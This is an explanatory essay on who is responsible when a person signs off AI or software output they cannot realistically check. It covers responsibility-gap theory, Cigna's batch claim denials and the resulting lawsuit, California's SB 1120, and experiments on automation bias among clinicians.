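# Responsibility for AI work that a human signs off but cannot realistically check

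## What a responsibility gap is and when a signature fails to close it

In much AI-assisted work, the system produces nearly all of the output and a person approves it. Suppose a city's housing department uses an AI system to draft 200 decisions a day on rent support, and one officer approves them. To know whether a draft is right, the officer has to compare it with the family's file, which takes about ten minutes. All 200 letters go out each evening under the officer's name. One day the system misreads a payslip, and a family that qualified for support is refused it and loses its home.

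Somebody ought to answer for that. But the officer never had time to open the file, the developer of the software has never heard of the family, and the manager who set the workload had nothing to do with the letter. A *responsibility gap* is a harm of this kind: someone ought to answer for it, though no person meets the usual conditions for responsibility. (Some philosophers doubt that such gaps really exist.)

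*Sign-off* is a named person's approval of an output, which makes that person formally answerable for it. The *reviewer* is the person whose job is to check an AI system's output before it takes effect. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system and sets the conditions of review, here the city. *Checking effort* is the time and expertise it takes to find out whether one output is right. *Nominal review* is review that formally takes place but can't be expected to catch errors, because the reviewer lacks the time, information, skill or authority. The officer has time for only 48 ten-minute checks in an eight-hour day, so approval of the other 152 letters is nominal review.

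### Control, knowledge and three kinds of responsibility

It is usually fair to hold a person responsible for a harm only if they had both control and knowledge. Control means that they could have acted differently and that doing so would have changed the outcome. Knowledge means that they understood what they were doing and what might result, or could reasonably have found out.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, divide this more finely for people who supervise AI systems. A supervisor needs causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge to see a risk and know what would avert it), and self-control, which includes being able to keep paying attention. On their account, these three suffice for moral responsibility, and oversight is also effective if the supervisor has fitting intentions, meaning they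 want to reduce the risk. Pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work, don't count as causal power. The housing officer's reject button works, so the officer has causal power over any single letter, but has epistemic access for at most 48 letters.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how much choice people need before they feel responsible. In it, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the group. Participants could also reject all of them. The last situation ended in a crash whatever they chose, and afterwards they rated their own responsibility. Those with one selectable action felt less responsible than everyone else, and also felt that they had known less and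 caused less. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were similar in all groups, so participants who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible.

The one-option group felt least responsible but made the most accurate decisions, because the AI never greyed out the right answer before the last round. Participants rejected every action in under 2 percent of decisions. Faas and colleagues attribute this to rejection being a pseudo-choice that could not resolve the situation. The participants were recruited online and had nothing at stake, and feeling responsible is different from being responsible. Still, many approval screens similarly offer one action to select and a refusal that people almost never use.

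There are also different kinds of responsibility. *Blameworthiness* is deserving blame, *answerability* is owing an explanation, and *liability* is having to pay or face punishment in law. These often occur separately. For example, an employer may have to pay for a driver's crash without deserving any blame for it. Because of the officer's signature, the family knows whom to write to, and a court may have a name to start from. But the signature doesn't make the officer blameworthy for the misread payslip, because signing a letter adds no control over its contents or knowledge of them.

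An obvious reply is that the officer should not have signed. Philosophers call this *tracing*, which means holding someone responsible for a harm because an earlier choice of theirs left them unable to prevent it. The standard example is a drunk driver, who cannot steer properly at the moment of the crash but chose to drink. How well tracing applies to the officer depends on what choice they had. They have little ground to object to being held responsible if they could have asked for fewer letters but preferred an easy day. They have a stronger objection if the city would have replaced them the next morning for refusing, and in that case responsibility traces further back, to whoever set the number at 200.

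### Matthias's learning machines

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts with how we ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The manufacturer's manual specifies what the machine will do. An operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the specification. For example, a person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns normally and sets the house on fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. Sometimes nobody has enough control to be responsible. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, the technician is not responsible and society bears the loss.

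Machines that keep learning after delivery disrupt this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, seriously harming a business deal. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters since installation. The delay is also not a defect in the usual sense, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias then reviews the programming techniques of his day and finds that the programmer has less control with each one. Anyone can inspect hand-written code line by line, but testers have to use a neural network's behaviour to infer what it has learned. With genetic programming, the machine writes the program. He concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to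 bear responsibility for them. He also thinks society cannot realistically do without such machines, so morality and law will have to find a way to deal with the gap.

Another of Matthias's cases is a machine that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsies in rural areas without a senior pathologist. In a footnote, the passage that matters most for sign-off, he considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He calls this "the trivial solution" and rejects it because if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine.

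Deployers have since adopted the trivial solution anyway, in a form Matthias did not consider. They name an actual expert before anything goes wrong, but experts' time is scarce, so one expert covers hundreds of outputs. Matthias did recognize that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons as well as in principle, for instance where the machine has better information than its operator or works too fast to follow. Both of these conditions apply to many reviewers. In his cases, people who look for a responsible person afterwards find no one, whereas under partial automation they find a signature, which makes the gap much easier to overlook.

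Partial automation also blurs the distinction between *assistance*, where a person makes the decision with AI help, and *autonomy*, where the system's output takes effect without a person's decision. A lot of law may come to depend on this distinction. The housing department would surely describe its system as assistance, but with 152 letters a day it is hard to say what the officer decided. Nominal review would be the hardest case for a *bright line*, a legal rule that sorts every system into one of two classes by a stated test, with different duties for each. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) make a finer distinction between trivial monitoring, a single human action at the endpoint (as in sign-off), and close involvement throughout. They argue that choosing among such set-ups means trading the attribution of legal responsibility against the technical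 explainability of the AI.

### Four gaps

Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility as one thing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that he had found one of at least four gaps. The right-hand column applies their scheme to the invented case.

| Gap | What is missing | In the housing department |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame or punishment for the harm | No individual could have predicted or prevented this particular misreading |
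| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to others | The officer cannot tell the family why the answer was no |
| Public accountability | A public agency that can explain its conduct to citizens | The reasoning sits in a contractor's software |
| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job, and who are able to do it | Engineers, managers and the officer each assume that someone else is checking |

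Learning machines are one of several causes of responsibility gaps. Bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before AI because so many people contributed to an outcome that no single contribution amounted to a fault, which the literature calls the problem of many hands. Moral accountability suffers when a doctor cannot see how a diagnostic system reached its result and so cannot explain it to the patient. Public accountability suffers when discretion moves from caseworkers, who used to meet citizens, to the programmers and analysts who turn legislation into software, often at private firms that do not have to answer to the public. In the active gap, some people do not recognise that they have an obligation, while others recognise it but cannot act on it because they lack the training or cannot resist pressure from above.

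A signature probably helps most with public accountability, because it gives the family an official to address, but the gain is modest when the official can only repeat the letter. The signature may well make the active gap worse, because engineers who know that a human approves every letter have a reason to worry less about payslips. This is a conjecture, but it fits Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's point that people have less reason to prevent harm when they can more reliably escape blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, examines the same four gaps and concludes that a nominal human supervisor does not close them.

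### The moral crumple zone

Someone tends to get blamed even when nobody fairly deserves it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for the position of a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology.

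Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Management had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had chosen to keep the reactor running. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

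Elish's second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot stopped working, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. Two of them had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Elish points out that, under the rules for certifying autopilots, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified amount of time to take over. So if the handover itself leads to an accident, only the pilot can count as having failed.

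A sign-off procedure can have the same structure. When the software drafts a letter and an officer approves it, as the procedure requires, both the software and the procedure have worked as designed. If the letter is wrong, then on paper only the officer can be at fault.

The operator does not always take the blame. The Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and blame went to the software and the manufacturer. Apart from patients reporting pain, the technicians had no way to see that anything was wrong, and the accidents did not become public for nearly two years, by which time inquiries had assigned the fault. So the crumple zone is a tendency, and it seems strongest when the news breaks quickly and the operator visibly had a chance to act. A signature is visible proof of that chance. Elish's evidence is a handful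 of accidents and their press coverage, mainly in the United States, and she leaves open how courts would divide the liability.

### Why reviewers miss errors even when they look

Even with enough time, a reviewer may show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence points against it. Experiments with doctors have measured this bias. The officer who does open the file may read the payslip with the draft's conclusion already in mind.

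Automation weakens the skills people need to supervise it. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses industrial plants and flight decks. Operators keep a skill by using it, and they retrieve knowledge quickly only if they retrieve it often. After years of watching an automatic system, an experienced operator may therefore be out of practice when it fails, and a failure calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would never acquire them. The housing department has the same problem if its officer learned the rules by writing decisions by hand and the officer's successor will only ever approve them.

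Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People also monitor a system less well after it has performed well for a long time. Bainbridge calls monitoring "an impossible task" when the deployer brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, since it is then unclear by what standard a human is supposed to judge the computer's decisions.

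Not all of Bainbridge's argument applies to paperwork. The half-hour limit concerns people watching a display, and a reviewer who compares a letter with a file is more active. The point about skill decay applies better. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat it as a central dilemma for human oversight of current AI systems. They also identify an organisational cause that Bainbridge did not dwell on, productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. In their framework, reviewers need to have the right information, pick out the relevant cues and interpret them correctly, have the authority and skill to step in, and have a workable way of doing so in the time available. A review can become nominal if any one of these is missing.

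### Counting the errors that pass

A small model shows how these things combine. Let N be the number of outputs a day, e the share of them that are wrong, c the share that the reviewer checks, and d the detection rate, meaning the chance that a check on a wrong output reveals the error. There are N·e wrong outputs. If the reviewer picks which ones to check at random, the checks cover a share c of the wrong ones and reveal a share d of those. So the number of errors that pass is

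N·e·(1 − c·d)

These figures are illustrative. The housing department has N = 200 letters a day and an error rate of e = 2%, so four letters a day are wrong. At ten minutes a check, the officer can check 48 letters in an eight-hour day, so c = 0.24. With a detection rate of d = 70%, the officer catches 4 × 0.24 × 0.7, or about 0.7 errors a day, and about 3.3 pass. Even with perfect detection, about three would still pass.

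The relevant number for judging blame is c·d, the chance that a reviewer who works steadily all day will stop any given error. Here it is about 17%, so a conscientious officer had about a five in six chance of missing the error in the family's letter.

| Outputs a day | Error rate | Detection rate | Wrong outputs | Caught | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 2% | 70% | 4 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
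| 400 | 2% | 70% | 8 | 0.67 | 7.33 |
| 200 | 1% | 70% | 2 | 0.34 | 1.66 |
| 400 | 1% | 70% | 4 | 0.34 | 3.66 |
| 200 | 1% | 35% | 2 | 0.17 | 1.83 |

If output doubles but the officer's working day stays the same length, the officer still makes 48 checks and catches the same number of errors. All the additional errors pass. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes the same imbalance in terms of marginal cost, which is very low for another output, while accountability needs someone's attention to the particular case. It proposes measuring how far an institution's capacity to explain, intervene and correct grows as its operations grow. In the model of the officer's day, the capacity to catch errors does not grow.

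When the error rate halves, the errors that pass halve too, which benefits the families, but the officer's chance of stopping any given error remains one in six. A deployer may well respond to a better system by giving it more work. At 400 letters and a 1% error rate, more errors pass each day than before the improvement. Bainbridge's point about long runs of good performance also suggests that the detection rate, d, will not stay constant. At a 2% error rate, the officer meets roughly one wrong letter a day among the 48 checked; at 1%, one every two days. If detection drops to 35% as a result and the number of letters stays the same, harm is still lower than at the start, but the officer catches only one error every six days.

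The model is crude in at least two ways. First, reviewers need not choose letters at random. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that act alone when they are confident of a single answer and pass uncertain cases to a person. If a similar system put half of the wrong letters among the 48 checked, the officer would catch 1.4 errors a day, twice as many as with random selection. Second, errors cluster. If the software misreads every payslip from one employer, a single good check can expose all of those errors.

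An officer who reads all 200 letters in a day has 2.4 minutes for each. If a skim that short catches more than 17% of errors, skimming every letter catches more errors than properly checking a quarter of them, and the records will show that the officer reviewed every letter. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take more than 33 hours of work a day, so the city would need five officers. The officer can choose between skimming and checking properly, and can try to stay alert, but the city decides how many letters there are and how many people read them.

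## Cigna's doctors and the batch denial of insurance claims

For more than a decade, Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has used software to pick out claims to refuse, and its doctors have signed the refusals many at a time. The arrangement is much like the invented housing department's. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and its partner The Capitol Forum described it in March 2023, using internal records and interviews with former Cigna doctors and executives. Policyholders sued Cigna four months later. They have not yet proved their allegations, and Cigna denies them.

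### From a billing code to a doctor's signature

The system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna uses it to review claims for about 50 relatively cheap tests and procedures, such as vitamin D tests and chemical peels, after the patient has had the treatment. The physician sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it considers each procedure medically necessary (more than 200 codes for a vitamin D test), and the software checks whether the billed diagnosis is on it. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. By Cigna's count, this happens with 94 percent of these claims.

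If the diagnosis is not on the list, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who reviews claims. The medical director can deny a whole batch of claims with an electronic signature. The patient then gets a letter, in that doctor's name, saying that the treatment was not medically necessary. The patient's physician can resubmit the bill with a different diagnosis code, or someone can appeal.

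The two sides disagree about what the doctors review before signing. Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors saw no patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit." In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in the lawsuit, Cigna's lawyers say that the doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information that came with the claim. The lawyers' list does not mention the patient's medical record.

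PxDx is a lookup table and does not learn, so Matthias's worry about machines that nobody can predict doesn't apply. People at Cigna wrote the list and can read it, and the software treats the same pair of codes the same way every time. Cigna (2023) said PxDx was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again rejected the word "algorithm" but admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. A procedure for looking up codes is an algorithm in the ordinary computing sense, so I would not put much weight on the word.

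This makes the case more useful for thinking about sign-off, because any problem with responsibility must come from the conditions of review. Replacing the table with a learning system would not give the doctors more time, and they would lose the list they can now check a denial against.

A list can also be wrong, or too coarse for a particular patient, even if the software applies it perfectly. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and in 2021 his doctor ordered a vitamin D test, which confirmed a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he probably could not have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. A medical director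 who only compared his codes with the list would not have noticed a problem. The failed first appeal suggests that individual review can also produce a bad decision.

### What 1.2 seconds amounts to

According to records that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. Assuming it takes five minutes to open a file and read the relevant part, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours. The last column of this table is based on an assumed 320 hours of work per full-time doctor in two months.

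| Time per claim | Hours for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 seconds | 17 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 16 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 78 |

The top row comes from a former Cigna doctor's estimate that a batch of 50 claims took ten seconds. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds per claim, a batch of 50 takes a minute. Both per-claim figures are a batch's time divided by the number of claims in it, so nobody may have looked at any single claim for even 1.2 seconds.

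One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. That is 20 hours of work at 1.2 seconds each, but 5,000 hours, or about thirty months of full-time work, at five minutes each. ProPublica has also reported court testimony, in a case involving the insurer Aetna, that one medical director can rule on 10,000 cases a year, which allows about 12 minutes a case. On ProPublica's account of PxDx, the share of outputs checked was close to zero, compared with 24 percent in the model of the housing officer's day.

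Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says that PxDx speeds up payment to physicians, that the denials are less than 1 percent of its claims, and that, because the treatment has already happened, nobody loses care. Its lawyers told the court that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that the evidence would show this, but they gave no other figure in that filing.

Some of this is compatible with ProPublica's account. If the 300,000 denials were the 6 percent of claims that were not paid automatically, the software paid about 4.7 million claims in the same two months without involving a doctor. The plaintiffs object to the denials, which carry a doctor's name, but not to those payments.

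Cigna also has a reasonable point about efficiency. When coverage depends on the diagnosis alone, a doctor may learn nothing useful from the rest of the file, and the patient's physician can correct a miscoded bill and resubmit it. But to be honest, Cigna would then have to tell the patient that the codes did not match, because a letter about medical necessity signed by a doctor implies that the doctor made a medical judgement.

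### Who set the pace and who gained

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, explained its economics to ProPublica. Ordinarily a nurse screens a claim and a medical director then reviews it, and former executives put the cost of processing a denial at up to a few hundred dollars. For a cheap test that could be more than the bill, so Cigna paid the claim. The cost of review had protected patients from some denials, and batch signing removed that protection by making denials cheaper to process.

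In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system, which helps to diagnose nerve damage. In an internal presentation that year, staff estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, but create "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. The estimated saving was about $135 per denial, so if an individual review costs $200, Cigna could gain from the denials only if its doctors did not review them one by one.

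Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Muney said that reviewing each denial manually would have meant hiring many more medical directors, which was a decision for Cigna rather than its doctors. Some executives wondered whether such fast denials were lawful, but Cigna's legal department told them the idea was fine, according to an executive who helped conceive the programme.

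*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, by Rucker and Armstrong, describes the experience of Debby Day, a medical director who said that her managers cared more about speed than about being right. Day reviewed cases that nurses had flagged for denial, so her account is not direct evidence about PxDx. According to Newser, she cleared fewer cases than her colleagues and retired in 2022 after Cigna placed her on a performance improvement programme. Cigna calls her a disgruntled former employee and says its policies do not encourage denials.

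Muney believes PxDx has saved billions of dollars. Cigna says the savings go to its clients, mainly employers, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. That would make sense for plans that employers fund and Cigna only administers. However, Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed for the policyholders, alleges that Cigna both funded and administered the plans of five of the six plaintiffs. If so, each denial under those plans saved Cigna money.

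Patients who are billed for a denied claim bear the loss themselves. In other cases the physician goes unpaid, since Cigna says that physicians in its network should not pass the cost on to patients. Cigna estimated in one document that 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of 300,000 denials would go unappealed.

A doctor who signs a batch of denials without reading them cannot tell which are wrong, but knows that the letters describe a judgement nobody has made. If ProPublica's account is right, that is a reason to place some blame on the doctors, although the people who designed the batches and counted the output had much more control.

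### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

ProPublica printed the names and denial totals of three medical directors, so they attracted some of the blame for what they signed, which largely fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. The lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, is against two Cigna companies and none of the doctors. In court, the doctors' signatures have mostly served as Cigna's defence.

The plaintiffs had health insurance through employers, so ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, governs much of the dispute. They allege that Cigna's policies promise decisions on medical necessity "by a Medical Director", and that PxDx made those decisions instead. Cigna answered that doctors did decide, because they used the tool and could approve or deny each claim.

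Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that answer in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, filed on 31 March 2025. At this stage of a case, a judge generally takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law. Drozd assumed for the sake of argument that Cigna had wide discretion to interpret its own plans. He held that, even with that discretion, Cigna could not read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

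He took the same view of section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code, which allows only a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

The plaintiffs still lost a good deal:

| Claim | Allowed to proceed for | Dismissed for |
| --- | --- | --- |
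| Payment of the denied benefits | Nobody | All six plaintiffs |
| Breach of fiduciary duty, for not running the plans by their own terms | Dababneh, Rentsch and Abbas | Kisting-Leung, Thornhill and Bredlow |
| Breach of California's unfair competition law | Dababneh and Abbas | Kisting-Leung, Thornhill, Bredlow and Rentsch |

The benefits claim failed because none of the six plaintiffs had pointed to specific plan terms that covered their treatment. Rentsch had waited too long to use the California law. Kisting-Leung, Thornhill and Bredlow lost their other two claims because PxDx had not processed their bills. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter and that these three had no such letters, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. Cigna had therefore denied the $198 ultrasound bill of Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named,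 without using PxDx.

Drozd allowed the plaintiffs to amend the complaint, but they chose to proceed with the remaining claims, which concern how Cigna made its decisions. Those claims could lead to an order that changes the process, whether or not any particular denial was wrong.

The two sides were still gathering evidence on 24 August 2026, when they filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). It lists only two plaintiffs, Dababneh and Rentsch, so only Dababneh still has a claim under California law. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The plaintiffs planned to ask in October for permission to represent a wider class, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. What Cigna's doctors did is still unproved, so Drozd's ruling is about what the law would require if the allegations are true. A similar case, *Snyder v. The Cigna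 Group*, is running in Connecticut.

### Would California's SB 1120 have stopped it?

In 2024 California passed Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. It bars health insurers from letting AI, an algorithm or any other software tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may make that decision.

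A rule about who may deny claims would probably not have stopped doctors from approving denials in batches. California already had such a rule in section 1367.01(e), and Cigna used PxDx anyway, with licensed doctors signing the denials. Drozd read that rule as requiring the doctor to actually make the decision, but more than a decade after Cigna had adopted the system.

SB 1120 goes further by also specifying what the review must involve. The clinician has to consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. A doctor who signs 50 denials without opening a file considers none of these. The law also covers review after treatment, and because it includes any "other software tool," it applies whether or not PxDx is an algorithm. If ProPublica's account is accurate, signing denials in batches this way would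 clearly break the law where it applies.

Whether anyone would notice is another matter. SB 1120 does not set a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload, and the patient's letter looks the same whether the doctor spent a second or ten minutes on it. In Cigna's case, the evidence was in internal spreadsheets that journalists happened to obtain. An insurer could also put a summary of the patient's history next to the approve button and leave the monthly targets as they were, and it would then be much harder to prove that the doctor had not considered it. (Other laws use different tests of genuine review.)

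SB 1120 also does not cover plans that employers fund themselves, because ERISA prevents states from applying their insurance rules to them. If Cigna is right that the savings from PxDx mostly go to employers, many of the denials may fall under such plans.

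## What happens when doctors check diagnostic AI

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent about a second on each claim, so PxDx doesn't show how well reviewers do under fair conditions. Experiments on diagnosis give better evidence, because the doctors can hear the heartbeat or see the mammogram themselves, and the researchers know which of the AI system's answers are wrong.

### A heart-sound system that stopped working

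Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations presented as coming from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had scored 96 percent in validation, but they had set the recommendations by hand. The recommendations were right for 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the second ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

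Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the system's recommendation, and those first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so the recordings had not become harder. From the second block on, participants did worse with the system than without it.

The system was wrong in every case in the last block, so 58 percent is also the share of its errors that participants caught. The model of the housing officer's day assumed that a ten-minute check would catch 70 percent, and tossing a coin would have caught half. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

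Participants' trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Their confidence in their own answers fell by a similar amount, but sooner. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the system.

That would have been a reasonable inference from what they knew. Suppose a doctor is right 80 percent of the time, believes the system is right 96 percent of the time, and assumes that the two make mistakes independently. When they disagree, the system should then be right about 86 percent of the time, so the doctor ought to defer. If the system's accuracy has dropped to 50 percent, it is right in only 20 percent of disagreements, but the doctor can't tell that from a single case. A hospital that gives its doctors an outdated accuracy figure is therefore responsible for some of the errors they miss.

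Of the 48 participants, all described as physicians in the abstract, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced physicians, although experience made no difference to the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken, so the bad advice may not explain the whole drop. It probably explains most of it, since the answers people gave before seeing the advice held up despite the mismatch. A real system would rarely collapse within 40 cases. However, the participants had no patients waiting and could replay each recording as often as they liked.

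### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

*Cognitive forcing* means making people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's, so that they compare two opinions instead of starting from the machine's. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help, but in the last block the group that decided first scored 52 percent and the group that saw the recommendation first scored 65 percent. With 24 people in each group, I would not conclude that deciding first does harm, but it clearly didn't help here.

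Other results are mixed. Xu, a researcher quoted in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, found that physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. Clinicians who saw the model's answer first scored 85 percent overall, and those who gave their own answer first scored 82 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the first group scored about 9 points higher.

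These findings are easier to reconcile if deferring helps with some advisers and hurts with others. GPT-4 was usually right about those cases, so clinicians who deferred to it usually benefited. But that doesn't explain the last block of heart sounds, where the group that deferred more should have done worse but did better.

A doctor who decides before seeing the AI's answer still has to resolve any disagreement. If the doctor hears a murmur and the AI's answer is "normal", listening to the same recording again may not show which is mistaken. The AI's answer may also depend on the doctor's. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when the clinician went first, but in 3 percent when the model did. They suspect that the model was anchoring on what the clinician had typed in.

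### Experience, training and feedback

Experience helps somewhat. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
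| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists always had an AI suggestion, so the gap does not show how many of those mammograms they would have misgraded on their own. Real systems also err much less often than the AI in the experiment, which was wrong 12 times in 40. Still, the experiment shows that when the AI is wrong, very experienced specialists can misgrade more than half of the cases, even though they look at the image themselves.

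Sánchez (2026) describes two experiments in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning. In one, the same wrong advice impaired physicians about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice. In the other, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six cases with a language model. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The course did not fully protect them, though it may have helped, since the experiment had no untrained group for comparison.

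Another remedy is to let doctors see how their patients fare. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tried this in two online experiments. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The doctor chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, and in the second experiment the drug had no effect.

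| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| Treated, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "less sensitive" | 56% | 37% |
| True effectiveness, 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Judged effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 70 | 68 |
| Judged effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51 | 47 |

In the first experiment, the average doctor withheld a useful drug from 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients, compared with 3 of the others. In the second, doctors rated a useless drug as moderately effective or better.

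Because the doctors followed the labels, they saw less of the evidence against those labels. In the second experiment, the average doctor left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn much about how such patients fare without the drug. But the average doctor also treated about 11 "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, which gave a fair chance to notice that the treated and untreated patients recovered equally often, and the average rating was still 47.

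The set-up was artificial. The participants were recruited through an online survey platform and reported being doctors, and they knew only the label for each patient. Vinas and colleagues did not tell them whether anyone had validated the system. Many probably assumed someone had, which is also a common assumption in real practice.

Telling people the correct answer after each case may help them work better with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind that result and found that only ten had given this feedback. In those ten, people with AI slightly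 outperformed the better of the two (by 0.12 standard deviations), while in the rest they did worse (by 0.17), though neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero.

Explanations of the AI's answer were associated with worse results when people got no feedback (−0.31) and better results when they did (+0.30, with wide uncertainty). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so these are only correlations. They are plausible, because an explanation can persuade people even when the answer is wrong, and feedback gives them a chance to discover the error.

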